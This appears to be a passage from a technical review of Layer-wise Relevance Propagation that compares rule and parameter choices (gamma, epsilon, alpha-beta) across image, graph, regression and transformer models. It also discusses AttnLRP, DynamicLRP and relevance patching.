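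Averaging over a dataset can cause the opposite problem. If a new parameter value improves the heatmaps for half the photographs and worsens them for the other half, the average can stay the same. Bansal and colleagues found that averages hid much of the variation in individual explanations. The plateau in the thesis may hide similar variation, because each area under the curve summarizes 50 images.

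Sensitivity also depended on the model. Bansal and colleagues repeated their tests on versions of the two networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the image. The accuracy scores of the explanations varied 2.4 times less for these robust versions than for the ordinary ones. However, the robust versions were worse at classifying images. For ResNet-50, accuracy was 56% instead of 76%.

When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of noisy image copies that SmoothGrad averages over, the heatmaps of an ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradients of a robust ResNet-50. The two networks had not changed, so the added similarity came from the explanation method. A large gamma in LRP also removes noise and could also make two models look more alike, but Bansal and colleagues did not test any LRP rules.

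They did include gradient times input as a representative of LRP and describe it as having no parameters. This is true of LRP-0, but choosing LRP-0 means setting gamma and epsilon to zero, and the other experiments show that this choice matters. The experiments here don't establish whether LRP is more or less sensitive than SmoothGrad or LIME, because none varied the parameters of all three on the same images and scored the results with the same measure. But LRP is clearly not unusual in giving different heatmaps for different parameters.

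### Steep and flat ranges

The sweeps consistently found that a gamma of zero in the lower convolutional layers is a poor choice for good localization or a fast fall in pixel-flipping. They also found similar workable values, and the common default of 0.25 lies within their range. Rao and colleagues found good localization from 0.1 upwards, Bermúdez Schettino's best values for the Tutorial composite began at about 0.1, and the best pixel-flipping score that Maess and colleagues measured on ImageNet was at γ = 0.3.

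Scores change steeply as γ rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and much less above that. This is partly because neither grid localization nor pixel-flipping penalizes a heatmap for losing class-specific detail within an object. Maess and colleagues, who did take target sensitivity into account, obtained their best combined score at γ = 0.04, in the middle of the steep range. Almost any γ from 0.1 upwards works for locating an object, but showing what distinguishes two breeds of dog requires a more careful choice.

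Gamma mainly affects target sensitivity in the fully connected layers. The results of Pahde and colleagues support the usual practice of applying LRP-0 or the epsilon rule there. They do not establish a precise threshold for gamma, since the smallest positive value in the search was 0.1.

There is less evidence on epsilon. The 2016 sweep and the thesis both had their best results at ε = 1, a million times the default in Zennit's presets. But the sweep used epsilon throughout the network and the thesis used it in the upper convolutional layers, whereas the presets use it only in the fully connected layers. These results suggest that epsilon can usefully absorb noise in convolutional layers, but they are no reason to change the default in other layers.

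Much of the agreement on gamma comes from VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in their number of layers. The best evidence from outside this family is ResNet-152, a much deeper network on which LRP also localized poorly at a gamma of 0.01 and well at 0.1. This suggests that the useful range does not change dramatically with depth, though the tested values are a factor of ten apart, so the tests could have missed a considerable shift.

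The effect of choosing between two standard composites can also depend on the architecture. Pahde and colleagues compared α = 1, β = 0 with α = 2, β = 1 in the convolutional layers, with the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers of both. After canonization, the two had the same faithfulness score, 0.39, for VGG-16. For EfficientNet-B0, a more recent convolutional network, they scored 0.30 and 0.20 respectively. Its activation function can produce negative values, which the standard rules are not designed to handle. A parameter range that works for VGG and ResNet is therefore a reasonable starting point for similar ReLU networks, but it needs to be tested again on other types of network.

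## Why the mix of rules changes with the dataset

Users of LRP often change the rules or parameters when they move to new data. In the 2015 comparison by Montavon and colleagues, α = 2, β = 1 suited CaffeNet but not GoogLeNet or the MNIST network. CaffeNet and GoogLeNet classify the same kind of photographs, so the difference between them is due to the network, not the data. For MNIST, the network, images, pixel range and task all differed.

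In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommend starting with α = 1, β = 0 in the hidden layers and a first-layer rule that fits the input. If users need negative relevance, or if the heatmaps are too diffuse, they recommend switching the hidden layers to α = 2, β = 1. If neither setting is satisfactory, they advise trying more rules and selecting the best by pixel-flipping. They also recommend choosing a network that suits LRP, with few fully connected layers and no positive biases, and training one if necessary.

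A new dataset can require a different mix of rules because of its inputs, the network trained on it, the output being explained, or what the user wants the heatmap to show.

### The range and meaning of the inputs

Deep Taylor decomposition leads to the positive-only rule for non-negative activations and to the box rule for bounded pixels. If an input can be any real number, the closest root point lies in the direction of the neuron's weights. Each input then changes in proportion to its weight, and the effect of this change on the neuron is again proportional to the weight. The result is the w² rule:

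R_j = Σ_k (w_jk² / Σ_i w_ik²) · R_k

Two inputs with weights of 3 and −1 receive 90% and 10% of the relevance, whatever their values.

Montavon and colleagues compared the w² and box rules on a network with one hidden layer that detects a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit. Pixel values ranged from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. Both rules gave blurred heatmaps, but only the box rule's heatmaps lined up well with the digits.

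The pixel coding may also explain part of the negative relevance that α = 2, β = 1 produced on MNIST. For the comparison with LRP, Montavon and colleagues applied the same LRP rule in every layer, including the first. A black pixel coded as −0.5 with a weight of 0.4 contributes −0.2, so empty background can receive negative relevance. They found negative relevance in black areas with some LRP settings. If black had been coded as zero, these pixels would have received none.

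Scientific data often contain variables with different units, which researchers standardize by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Under LRP-0, a variable then scores zero when it equals its training mean, rather than when it is zero in its original units. Suppose a linear model adds 0.5 to its output for every degree of temperature, and the training mean is 15 °C. At 10 °C, the temperature contributes 5 if the input is in degrees. If the input is standardized, the temperature contributes −2.5 and the bias supplies the other 7.5. The prediction is still 5, but the temperature now has a negative score because 10 °C is below the mean.

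In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) therefore class LRP as an attribution method with an implicit baseline, in which the method, not the user, sets the point of comparison. They standardized the data for a network that predicts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather researchers use as a simple model of chaos. Standardized variables also have no natural upper and lower limits, so anyone using the box rule would have to choose bounds.

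Text classifiers represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that can be positive or negative and have no individual meaning. Users score a word by adding up the relevance of its numbers. The 2017 tutorial mentions successful uses of the epsilon rule for classifying text. A positive-only rule would be a poor choice for many such tasks because it could not show that "boring" counted against classifying a film review as favourable. Transformers, which now process most text, raise further problems because of their attention layers.

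### The network trained on the data

A rule that seems to suit a dataset may instead suit the network that researchers usually train on it. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1, β = 0 for agents trained to play Atari games and variants of Pong, and with α = 2, β = 1 for agents trained to control a simulated arm with 26 muscles. The arm agents received information about joint angles and forces as well as images.

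They explain the choice by the signs of the inputs and activations. In the games, the pixels and ReLU activations are never negative. The arm agents can receive negative inputs, and their networks use leaky ReLUs, which can produce negative activations. However, every experiment used the w² rule in the first layer. This rule ignores the input values, so their signs cannot affect how that layer divides relevance. This leaves the leaky ReLU, a property of the network, as the reason for changing the rule in the hidden layers.

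Even the leaky ReLU does not strictly require α = 2, β = 1. The alpha-beta rule in the study separates contributions by sign, so it can also handle negative activations with α = 1, β = 0. But the deep Taylor justification for that setting no longer applies, because it assumes non-negative activations. The choice of α = 2, β = 1 was therefore based on theory, not on a measured advantage.

In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) measured how rules differ on the same trained networks. A graph neural network works on nodes joined by edges, and each layer combines a node's values with those of its neighbours. The researchers built artificial graphs in which they knew which nodes determined the class. In some graphs the signal came from a single node, and in others it was spread over a hub and its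 neighbours, a group of connected nodes (a pathway), or a branching cascade.

| Rule | Spread-out signal: true node ranked first | Spread-out signal: relevance on true nodes | Single node: ranked first | Single node: relevance on true node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon and gamma | 100% | about 93–98% | about 27–33% | about 17–23% |
| Alpha-beta and positive-only | about 60–64% | about 55–67% | about 27–33% | about 17–23% |

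The single-node columns give the range for all four rules together. For the spread-out signals, the epsilon and gamma rules were clearly better. This differs from the results for image classifiers such as VGG-19, where the positive-only rule localized well and rules close to LRP-0 did not. Graph networks usually have few layers, so there may have been less gradient noise for a positive-only rule to suppress, but the experiment did not test this by varying depth.

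The network may matter more than the rule when the signal comes from a single node. In the comparison of rules, the networks for this task were about 80% accurate, and the true node ranked first in at most a third of cases. In a separate comparison with other explanation methods, the network classified every test graph correctly, and LRP with the epsilon rule ranked the true node first in 70% of cases. The gap in ranking between the two comparisons is far larger than any difference among the four rules.

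Higgins and colleagues then used the epsilon rule to explain a breast cancer classifier, trained on gene activity from 1,222 samples and a network of known protein interactions. They did not repeat the comparison of the four rules on these data, and its results might not carry over. On the artificial hubs, LRP placed 92% of its attribution on the true nodes and integrated gradients placed 93%. In the breast cancer network, integrated gradients concentrated its attribution much more strongly around four known cancer genes, with enrichment ratios of 4.4 to 11.2, compared with 1.6 to 2.9 for LRP. Since these two methods performed almost equally well on artificial data but differed this much on real data, two LRP rules could do the same.

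### Classes, numbers and negative outputs

The positive-only rule does not separate classes well. This matters less if a network has only one output, such as a score for whether an image contains damage, because there is no second class to confuse with the first.

Regression networks predict a number, such as a temperature, and have no boundary between classes. Higgs and colleagues argue that this makes both the size and the direction of each input's effect important. The first equation of the Lorenz-63 system is a convenient example. It gives the rate at which x changes as 10(y − x), so y raises the rate and x lowers it. If y = 8 and x = 5, they contribute 80 and −50, and the rate is 30. If the two values are swapped, they contribute 50 and −80, and the rate is −30. A neuron that computed this rate would have the following relevances:

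| Rule | Rate 30: y | Rate 30: x | Rate −30: y | Rate −30: x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 80 | −50 | 50 | −80 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 30 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 60 | −30 | −60 | 30 |
| Generalized gamma, γ = 0.25 | 60 | −30 | 30 | −60 |

When the rate is positive, α = 2, β = 1 shows the effect of x, which the positive-only rule hides. When the rate is negative, both alpha-beta settings give the wrong signs, as the positive-only rule did in the earlier example with a score of −2. LRP-0 and the generalized gamma rule give the correct signs in both cases. Switching to α = 2, β = 1 to obtain negative relevance is therefore safe only if the output is positive.

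This problem can affect the arm agents of Beylier and colleagues. Each output lies between −1 and 1 and indicates whether a muscle's activation should decrease, stay the same or increase. The researchers chose zero as the reference value because it means no change. A command to relax a muscle is therefore negative, and an alpha-beta rule at the output would reverse the signs of the inputs that contributed to it.

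Not every regression output has such a natural reference. A forecast of 25 °C is 5 degrees above a reference of 20 °C but 5 degrees below one of 30 °C. With LRP-0, the input scores are the same for both references, because changing the reference only changes the bias of the output neuron. With the alpha-beta rule, the input scores for one reference have the opposite signs to those for the other. Researchers who explain regression outputs with this rule should therefore report the reference value along with alpha and beta.

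Summing absolute scores also loses the direction. Higgs and colleagues sum them across all three outputs to get one importance value per input, but they warn that this removes the sign, the feature that most clearly distinguishes the families of explanation methods they compared. If a user plans to take absolute values, a rule's ability to show negative relevance matters less, though the rule still affects the size of the scores.

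### What the user wants to see

The 2017 tutorial gives two different reasons for switching from α = 1, β = 0 to α = 2, β = 1. The user may need negative relevance, which depends on what they want to know, or may find the heatmap too diffuse, which is a judgement of its appearance. If the network uses evidence from the whole image, a diffuse heatmap is correct, and a sparser one may hide this.

For example, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, trained two networks, each to detect a different kind of damage in photographs of barley kernels. Pink fusarium is a fungal infection that leaves pink markings and often makes the whole kernel look unhealthy. Skinned kernels have lost part of their husk. Both networks classified about 96% of the test images correctly.

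They compared 13 explanation methods, including three Zennit presets, and merged batch normalization into the convolutions before applying LRP. EpsilonPlusFlat and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat differ only in alpha and beta. EpsilonGammaBox differs from the other two in both the convolutional layers and the first layer, so its results do not show which difference mattered.

| Measure | EpsilonPlusFlat | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | EpsilonGammaBox |
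|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rank out of 14, pink fusarium | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Overall rank out of 14, skinned | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Stability under rotation, pink fusarium | 0.704 | 0.583 | 0.550 |
| Stability under rotation, skinned | 0.718 | 0.587 | 0.471 |
| Pixel-flipping, mean of colours, pink fusarium | 0.446 | 0.391 | 0.492 |
| Pixel-flipping, largest absolute value, pink fusarium | 0.407 | 0.391 | 0.385 |
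| Pixel-flipping, mean of colours, skinned | 0.658 | 0.571 | 0.573 |
| Pixel-flipping, largest absolute value, skinned | 0.605 | 0.568 | 0.610 |
| Relevance inside expert's markings, pink fusarium | 0.485 | 0.551 | 0.469 |

Higher scores are better in all rows except the ranks. The fourteenth place in the ranking comes from an average of the methods' heatmaps.

The best preset depends on the measure. EpsilonPlusFlat gave the most stable heatmaps when the researchers rotated the image. With α = 2, β = 1, more of the relevance lay inside the areas that an expert had marked as pink fusarium. For pink fusarium, EpsilonGammaBox had the best pixel-flipping score of the three presets when the researchers took the mean or maximum of the relevance of a pixel's three colour values. It came last when they used the largest absolute value, although the differences were then about as large as the statistical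 uncertainty. Averaging keeps the sign of the relevance but taking absolute values removes it, so the way colour values are combined after LRP can also change which rule looks best.

The overall ranking also depends on how the measures are combined. Tětková and colleagues averaged reciprocal ranks, so first place counts 1, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3. This favours a method that is excellent on some measures over one that is good on all of them. For example, a method that comes first on one measure and tenth on another averages 0.55, while a method that comes second on both averages 0.5. Tětková and colleagues recommend EpsilonPlusFlat only for their grain images and network design, and advise repeating the whole evaluation for other data or models.

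### Dataset or model?

In most of the studies, the model changed along with the data, so these results are not enough to conclude that each dataset needs its own mix of rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues, for example, used CaffeNet for Pascal VOC and VGG-16 for ImageNet. Beylier and colleagues changed the inputs, the activation function and the task together.

The grain study comes closer to isolating the effect of the data, because the images came from the same type of instrument and both networks had the same architecture. The researchers also measured how much each heatmap changed when they altered the image slightly, where a lower value is better:

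| Damage | EpsilonPlusFlat | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | EpsilonGammaBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink fusarium | 1.443 | 1.330 | 1.347 |
| Skinned | 1.756 | 2.318 | 2.001 |

The stability ranking of the three presets reversed completely between pink fusarium and skinned kernels, with EpsilonPlusFlat moving from least to most stable. The ranking can therefore change even if the architecture does not.

Still, the two networks' weights reflect differences in training as well as in images, because Tětková and colleagues tuned the training separately for each task. The weight decay, which penalizes large weights, was 0.00184 for pink fusarium and 0.78410 for skinned kernels, more than 400 times as high. The reversal could therefore come from the type of damage, the training procedure or both.

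The dataset can also matter when the network stays the same, because the cancellation ratio depends on the activations. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights of 2 and −1. If an image produces input activations of 3 and 1, the contributions are 6 and −1. The absolute values of the scores then add up to 1.4 times the neuron's relevance with LRP-0 and 1.3 times with γ = 0.25. If another image produces activations of 3 and 5, the contributions are 6 and −5, and the factor is 11 with LRP-0 and 5 with γ = 0.25. Raising γ from 0 to 0.25 therefore changes the combined size of the scores only slightly for the first image but more than halves it for the second. A dataset with many images of the second kind could benefit from a larger γ.

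To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare several rules on different groups of images within one trained network, then repeat the comparison on other networks. The model would be responsible if the best rule changed only between networks, and the data would be responsible if it changed between image groups within one network. Until such experiments are done, the evidence supports choosing rules for each combination of trained model and task, but not for the dataset alone.

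### Choosing before or after looking at heatmaps

Researchers can choose some rules before seeing any heatmaps. The permitted pixel range determines the bounds of the box rule, and the activation function determines whether the deep Taylor argument for the positive-only rule applies. What the researcher hopes to find cannot influence these choices, but the resulting heatmaps can still be poor. For example, EpsilonGammaBox, which contains the box rule designed for pixels, ranked thirteenth out of 14 for skinned kernels.

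Choosing a rule because its heatmaps look right risks confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's expectations. Suppose a researcher believes that a network recognizes dogs by their heads, tries ten settings and keeps the one whose heatmap marks the head most clearly. The heatmap seems to confirm the belief, but the researcher would probably have found a similar one even if the network relied on something else. If each setting independently had a 20% chance of marking the head by accident, the chance that at least one of the ten did so would be 89%. Real settings produce related heatmaps, so the actual chance would be lower, but still higher than for a single setting chosen in advance.

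Expert knowledge does not remove the problem because, as Higgs and colleagues point out, an explanation can match a scientist's understanding and still fail to reflect how the model works. They calculated reference explanations for the Lorenz-63 system directly from its equations, and found that the network's explanations sometimes differed most from these references where its forecasts were best. Adjusting the LRP rules until the heatmaps agree with the physics could therefore hide that the network has learned something different.

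The grain study shows the same risk with human judgement. Tětková and colleagues ran pixel-flipping on the expert's markings as if they were a heatmap. The markings scored 0.499 for skinned kernels but only 0.180 for pink fusarium, where EpsilonPlusFlat scored between 0.407 and 0.446. The pink fusarium network apparently relied on much that the expert had not marked. The preset with α = 2, β = 1 agreed best with these markings by share of relevance but did not have the best pixel-flipping score. Choosing the rule by agreement with the expert would thus have favoured a heatmap that described the expert's reasoning better than the network's.

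Selecting a rule by pixel-flipping, as the 2017 tutorial suggests, at least tests the heatmap against the network's behaviour, but the researcher still has to choose what replaces the removed features. Montavon and colleagues set patches of handwritten digits to black, and for text they describe setting a word's embedding to zero. Tětková and colleagues replaced pixels with the average colour of the image. If a whole kernel is pinkish, the average colour is probably pinkish too, so replacing a pink spot with it may remove only part of the evidence for fusarium. Different replacement colours could therefore favour different rules.

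Researchers can also test a claim drawn from a heatmap by changing the model's input. Beylier and colleagues cite Atrey and colleagues, who found that only 7% of interpretability claims had been tested experimentally. In Beylier and colleagues' study, LRP indicated that two types of agent playing the game Breakout gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, compared with about 20% for two other types. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the scores of the agents that had focused on them collapsed, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the score display or a wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. These results support the conclusion about the bricks without relying on how the heatmaps looked, but they do not show that α = 1, β = 0 was the best setting.

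## Rules and parameters for transformers

Most of the experiments so far used convolutional networks with ReLUs. Language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, which contain operations that the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules do not cover.

A transformer represents every token, which may be a word, part of a word or a patch of an image, by a list of numbers. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The attention layer first computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The product of one token's query and another's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The output for token j is a weighted sum of the values:

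O_jp = Σ_i A_ji V_ip

Here A_ji is the weight that token j assigns to token i, and V_ip is the p-th number in the value vector of token i.

The rules for ReLU networks assume that a neuron adds up activations multiplied by fixed weights. In attention, both factors depend on the input, and softmax and the normalization layers are not weighted sums. The usual activation functions, GELU and SiLU, can also produce negative values, so the plain gamma rule can enlarge the wrong contributions. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives rules for attention, softmax and normalization. For linear layers, it keeps the epsilon rule or the generalized gamma rule, which handles both signs.

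### Products of two activations

Suppose a token has attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on values of 4 and −2. The contributions are 3 and −0.5, so the output is 2.5. Let the output's relevance also be 2.5. LRP-0 assigns 3 and −0.5 to the values if it treats the attention weights as fixed, or to the attention weights if it treats the values as fixed. Doing both distributes a total of 5, twice the available relevance.

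AttnLRP divides every contribution equally between its two factors. Leaving out epsilon, the attention weight A_ji receives

Σ_p A_ji V_ip / (2 O_jp) · R_jp

and the value V_ip receives the same expression summed over j. In the example, the values and the attention weights each get 1.5 and −0.25. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal division with Shapley values, a method from game theory that gives each player credit for its average effect on the outcome. A product is zero as soon as either factor is zero, so both factors deserve the same credit.

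An older variant called CP-LRP, attributed to Ameen Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values. The queries and keys receive none, so CP-LRP cannot show why a token received a high attention weight. Both variants conserve relevance, so conservation is no reason to prefer either one.

### Softmax

In AttnLRP, the relevance of the attention weights has to pass through softmax to the scores. If x_i is a score, s_i the resulting attention weight and R_i the relevance of that weight, the score receives

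x_i · (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that this is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone.

Scores of 1.10 and 0 produce the attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Propagating the weights' relevances of 1.5 and −0.25 back through softmax gives the scores relevances of 0.62 and 0. The missing 0.63 belongs to an implied bias, because softmax gives N tokens a weight of 1/N each even when all scores are zero. A quarter of the original 2.5 has disappeared, even though epsilon is zero. If one attention weight is almost 1 and the others are almost 0, nearly all the relevance assigned to the weights disappears.

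Forcing softmax to conserve relevance has worse effects. Some earlier variants pass the relevance of each attention weight unchanged to its score, so the second score in the example would have a relevance of −0.25 and a value of 0. If that zero is the sum of contributions of 1 and −1, the next step divides by ε alone. With ε = 0.000001, the two contributions receive −250,000 and 250,000. Achtibat and colleagues tried this on the language model Llama 2, and relevance reached magnitudes of about 10^15, compared with at most 4 for AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Spreading the implied bias evenly over the scores led to a similar explosion.

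### Normalization and activation functions

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a common alternative, only divides by their root mean square. Doubling all the activations leaves the output of either almost unchanged, so the gradient in the direction of the input is close to zero, and gradient times input loses almost all the relevance.

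AttnLRP and CP-LRP both treat the divisor in layer normalization as a constant, so relevance passes through the division unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule, previously a heuristic, from a Taylor expansion at zero. Under this rule, a very large input receives no relevance for increasing the divisor and so shrinking all the other values.

An activation function has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. In terms of gradients, this means replacing the slope φ′(z) with the ratio φ(z)/z, as Ancona and colleagues showed for LRP-0. For GELU and SiLU, this ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so the scores do not explode the way they do with sigmoid and softplus.

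### AttnLRP as a modified gradient

The proof that LRP-0 equals gradient times input wrote relevance as an activation times a factor. The same approach works here. If a product y = a · v has the relevance y · c, half of it is a · (v c / 2). The factor of a is therefore half its ordinary gradient. The other rules translate in the same way:

| Operation | What happens to relevance | Change to the ordinary gradient |
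|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, negligible epsilon | Divided as in LRP-0 | None |
| Product of two activations | Half to each factor | Halve it |
| Softmax | Implied bias absorbs part | None |
| Normalization | Passes unchanged through the division | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| GELU or SiLU | Passes unchanged | Use φ(z)/z as the slope |

Running one backward pass with these changes and multiplying the resulting gradient by the input gives the AttnLRP heatmap. Arras and colleagues propose this as simpler and faster than replacing the backward function of every layer. LXT, the library that accompanies AttnLRP, also offers a slower version that applies the rules explicitly. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the gradient form for forecasting models and averages the absolute relevance of each input over many samples.

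With a negligible epsilon, this form has no numerical parameter to tune, but the user still has to choose how to treat products, softmax and normalization, and whether the linear layers need a larger epsilon or a gamma.

### Epsilon in language models

Achtibat and colleagues use the epsilon rule in all linear layers of language models, where epsilon only prevents division by zero. They tested it on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL.

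For Llama 2, they removed tokens in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. The tasks were classifying film reviews and predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. For the other two models, they counted how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer to a question about a text. Higher is better in both tests. Starting from CP-LRP, they introduced the AttnLRP rules for one type of layer at a time:

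| Rules | Llama 2, reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| + AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| + AttnLRP in gated layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| + AttnLRP in the router | – | – | 0.96 | – |

Llama 2 and Mixtral have gated feed-forward networks, which multiply two activations. Mixtral also has a router, which uses softmax to choose the sub-networks that process each token. Flan-T5 has neither.

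Because epsilon is negligible, the linear layers follow practically the same rule in every row, so the differences must come from the rules for the other operations. In Mixtral, changing only those rules raised the share of correct tokens from 0.50 to 0.96.

These experiments do not show that a negligible epsilon is the best choice, because Achtibat and colleagues published no language-model scores for a larger epsilon or for gamma in the linear layers. They left out gamma because they saw no noise in the language-model heatmaps, and they suspect this is due to the discrete nature of text. They judged this by eye, however, and noise is harder to see in a row of coloured words than in an image.

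The number format also matters. The computations used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant decimal digits, so adding 0.000001 to a denominator has no effect unless the denominator is below about 0.0005. Two programs with the same small epsilon can therefore behave differently at weakly driven neurons if one uses a more precise format.

### Gamma in vision transformers

In vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues found that the epsilon rule did produce noisy heatmaps. They searched for a composite by removing pixels in the same two orders and measuring the area between the curves. Instead of choosing a gamma for every layer, they grouped layers by type:

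| Layer type | Rules tried | Rule chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | γ = 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25; α = 2, β = 1; positive-only | γ = 0.25 |
| Linear layers outside attention | The same five | γ = 0.05 |
| Query, key and value layers | Epsilon; γ = 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25; positive-only | Epsilon |
| Output layer of attention | Epsilon; γ = 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 | Epsilon |

For the linear layers outside attention, the best gamma was the smallest tested, so a smaller value might have done better. Epsilon and gamma performed about equally well in the query, key and value layers, but epsilon was clearly better in the output layer.

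AttnLRP also tests several softmax rules for vision transformers. Passing relevance through softmax with the positive-only rule gave the most faithful heatmaps, so AttnLRP uses a different softmax rule for these models than for language models. Because the positive-only rule takes more computation, the paper recommends passing no relevance through softmax, as in CP-LRP, when speed matters.

The final comparison used 3,200 ImageNet images and three vision transformers. It included KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by hiding many combinations of image regions:

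| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP, epsilon everywhere | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, chosen composite | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, epsilon everywhere | 2.79 | – | – |
| AttnLRP, chosen composite | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |

For ViT-B-16, the chosen composite raised AttnLRP's score by 3.40, while switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP with that composite added only 0.13. The pattern was reversed in Mixtral, where the treatment of the non-linear operations made a large difference.

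The composite also changed the ranking of methods. With the epsilon rule everywhere, CP-LRP scored lower than KernelSHAP on two of the three networks, but with the chosen composite it scored higher on all three. This comparison somewhat favours LRP, because the researchers selected the composite using the same measure they used to rank the methods. They also tuned several competing methods but ran KernelSHAP mostly with default settings.

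The search selected the same composite for the two larger networks, but Achtibat and colleagues warn that other models may need different gammas. They list having to adjust gamma in vision transformers among the method's limitations.

### DynamicLRP

LXT needs adapted code for each family of models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which instead defines a rule for each basic tensor operation, such as an addition or a matrix product. Deep learning software records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP follows this graph backwards and applies the matching rule at each operation.

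The computation graph stores only the values needed to compute the gradient. An addition has a gradient of 1 for both inputs, so the software does not keep their values, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the division and continues down the graph until it can recover the missing values, then returns to the postponed step and passes the relevance on. With rules for 47 types of operation, it covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including language, image and audio models.

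Working at this level requires a rule for addition, which Lee and Millan Arias base on absolute values. Suppose a residual connection adds 5 and −4, and their sum, 1, has a relevance of 1. LRP-0 assigns the inputs relevances of 5 and −4, whereas the absolute-value rule assigns them 0.56 and 0.44. The absolute-value rule keeps the scores from growing, much as a large gamma does, but it assigns positive relevance to an input that lowered the sum. DynamicLRP therefore includes a form of noise suppression that is not among its parameters.

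For ViT-B-16, Lee and Millan Arias set gamma to 0.001 in the linear layers and 130 in the convolution. The first value is 50 times smaller than the one Achtibat and colleagues chose, and the second is 520 times larger. With these settings, the linear layers behave almost as they would under LRP-0, and the convolution almost as it would under the positive-only rule. Lee and Millan Arias intended the settings to reproduce AttnLRP's behaviour, and both implementations scored 1.46 for the area between the two removal curves, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients.

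Equal scores with such different gammas could mean that the plateau is wide, or that the addition rule makes gamma in the linear layers less necessary. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the two programs differ in more than gamma. It does suggest that a gamma tuned in one implementation may not work well in another.

The comparison with Zennit on the convolutional network VGG16 was also close. DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and Zennit 1.69, but DynamicLRP's advantage came entirely from the test that removes the least relevant pixels first. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the output fell faster with Zennit's heatmap. The paper's text and table captions differ on which of the two image datasets was used with which network.

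In the language experiments, Lee and Millan Arias used γ = 0.001 for the linear layers of both models. The highest-scoring token was inside the correct answer for 93.7% of the questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large. Achtibat and colleagues reported 94% for the larger Flan-T5-XL with the epsilon rule. The models and the selection of questions differed, so we cannot tell from these results whether the small gamma helped.

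### Relevance patching

LRP can also score components inside a language model, which helps researchers find circuits, the small groups of components that produce a particular behaviour. In the standard test, activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt, replace a component's activation with its activation from another prompt, and record how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every component.

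Attribution patching estimates all these effects with a single backward pass, by multiplying the difference between a component's two activations by the gradient of the output. Relevance patching, or *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), replaces this gradient with the LRP factor, relevance divided by activation.

The test used sentences such as "After B and A went to the shop, B gave a book to A", in which the model has to predict the final name. Each of the 100 prompt pairs had an original prompt and a version with the two names swapped. The table shows each estimate's correlation with activation patching results for five of the eight models. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

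| Model | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP | Attention output: gradient | Attention output: RelP | Feed-forward output: gradient | Feed-forward output: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
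| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The exception was the attention output of GPT-2 Small, where both correlations were at least 0.96.

RelP achieved this without numerical parameters. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0 in the linear layers, treated the divisor in normalization as a constant, and replaced the slope of the activation functions with the ratio φ(z)/z. In the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, they also halved the gradient at the gates. They used no special rule for attention. As in the language-model experiments with AttnLRP, the improvement must come from the non-linear operations, but this experiment does not show how much each rule contributed.

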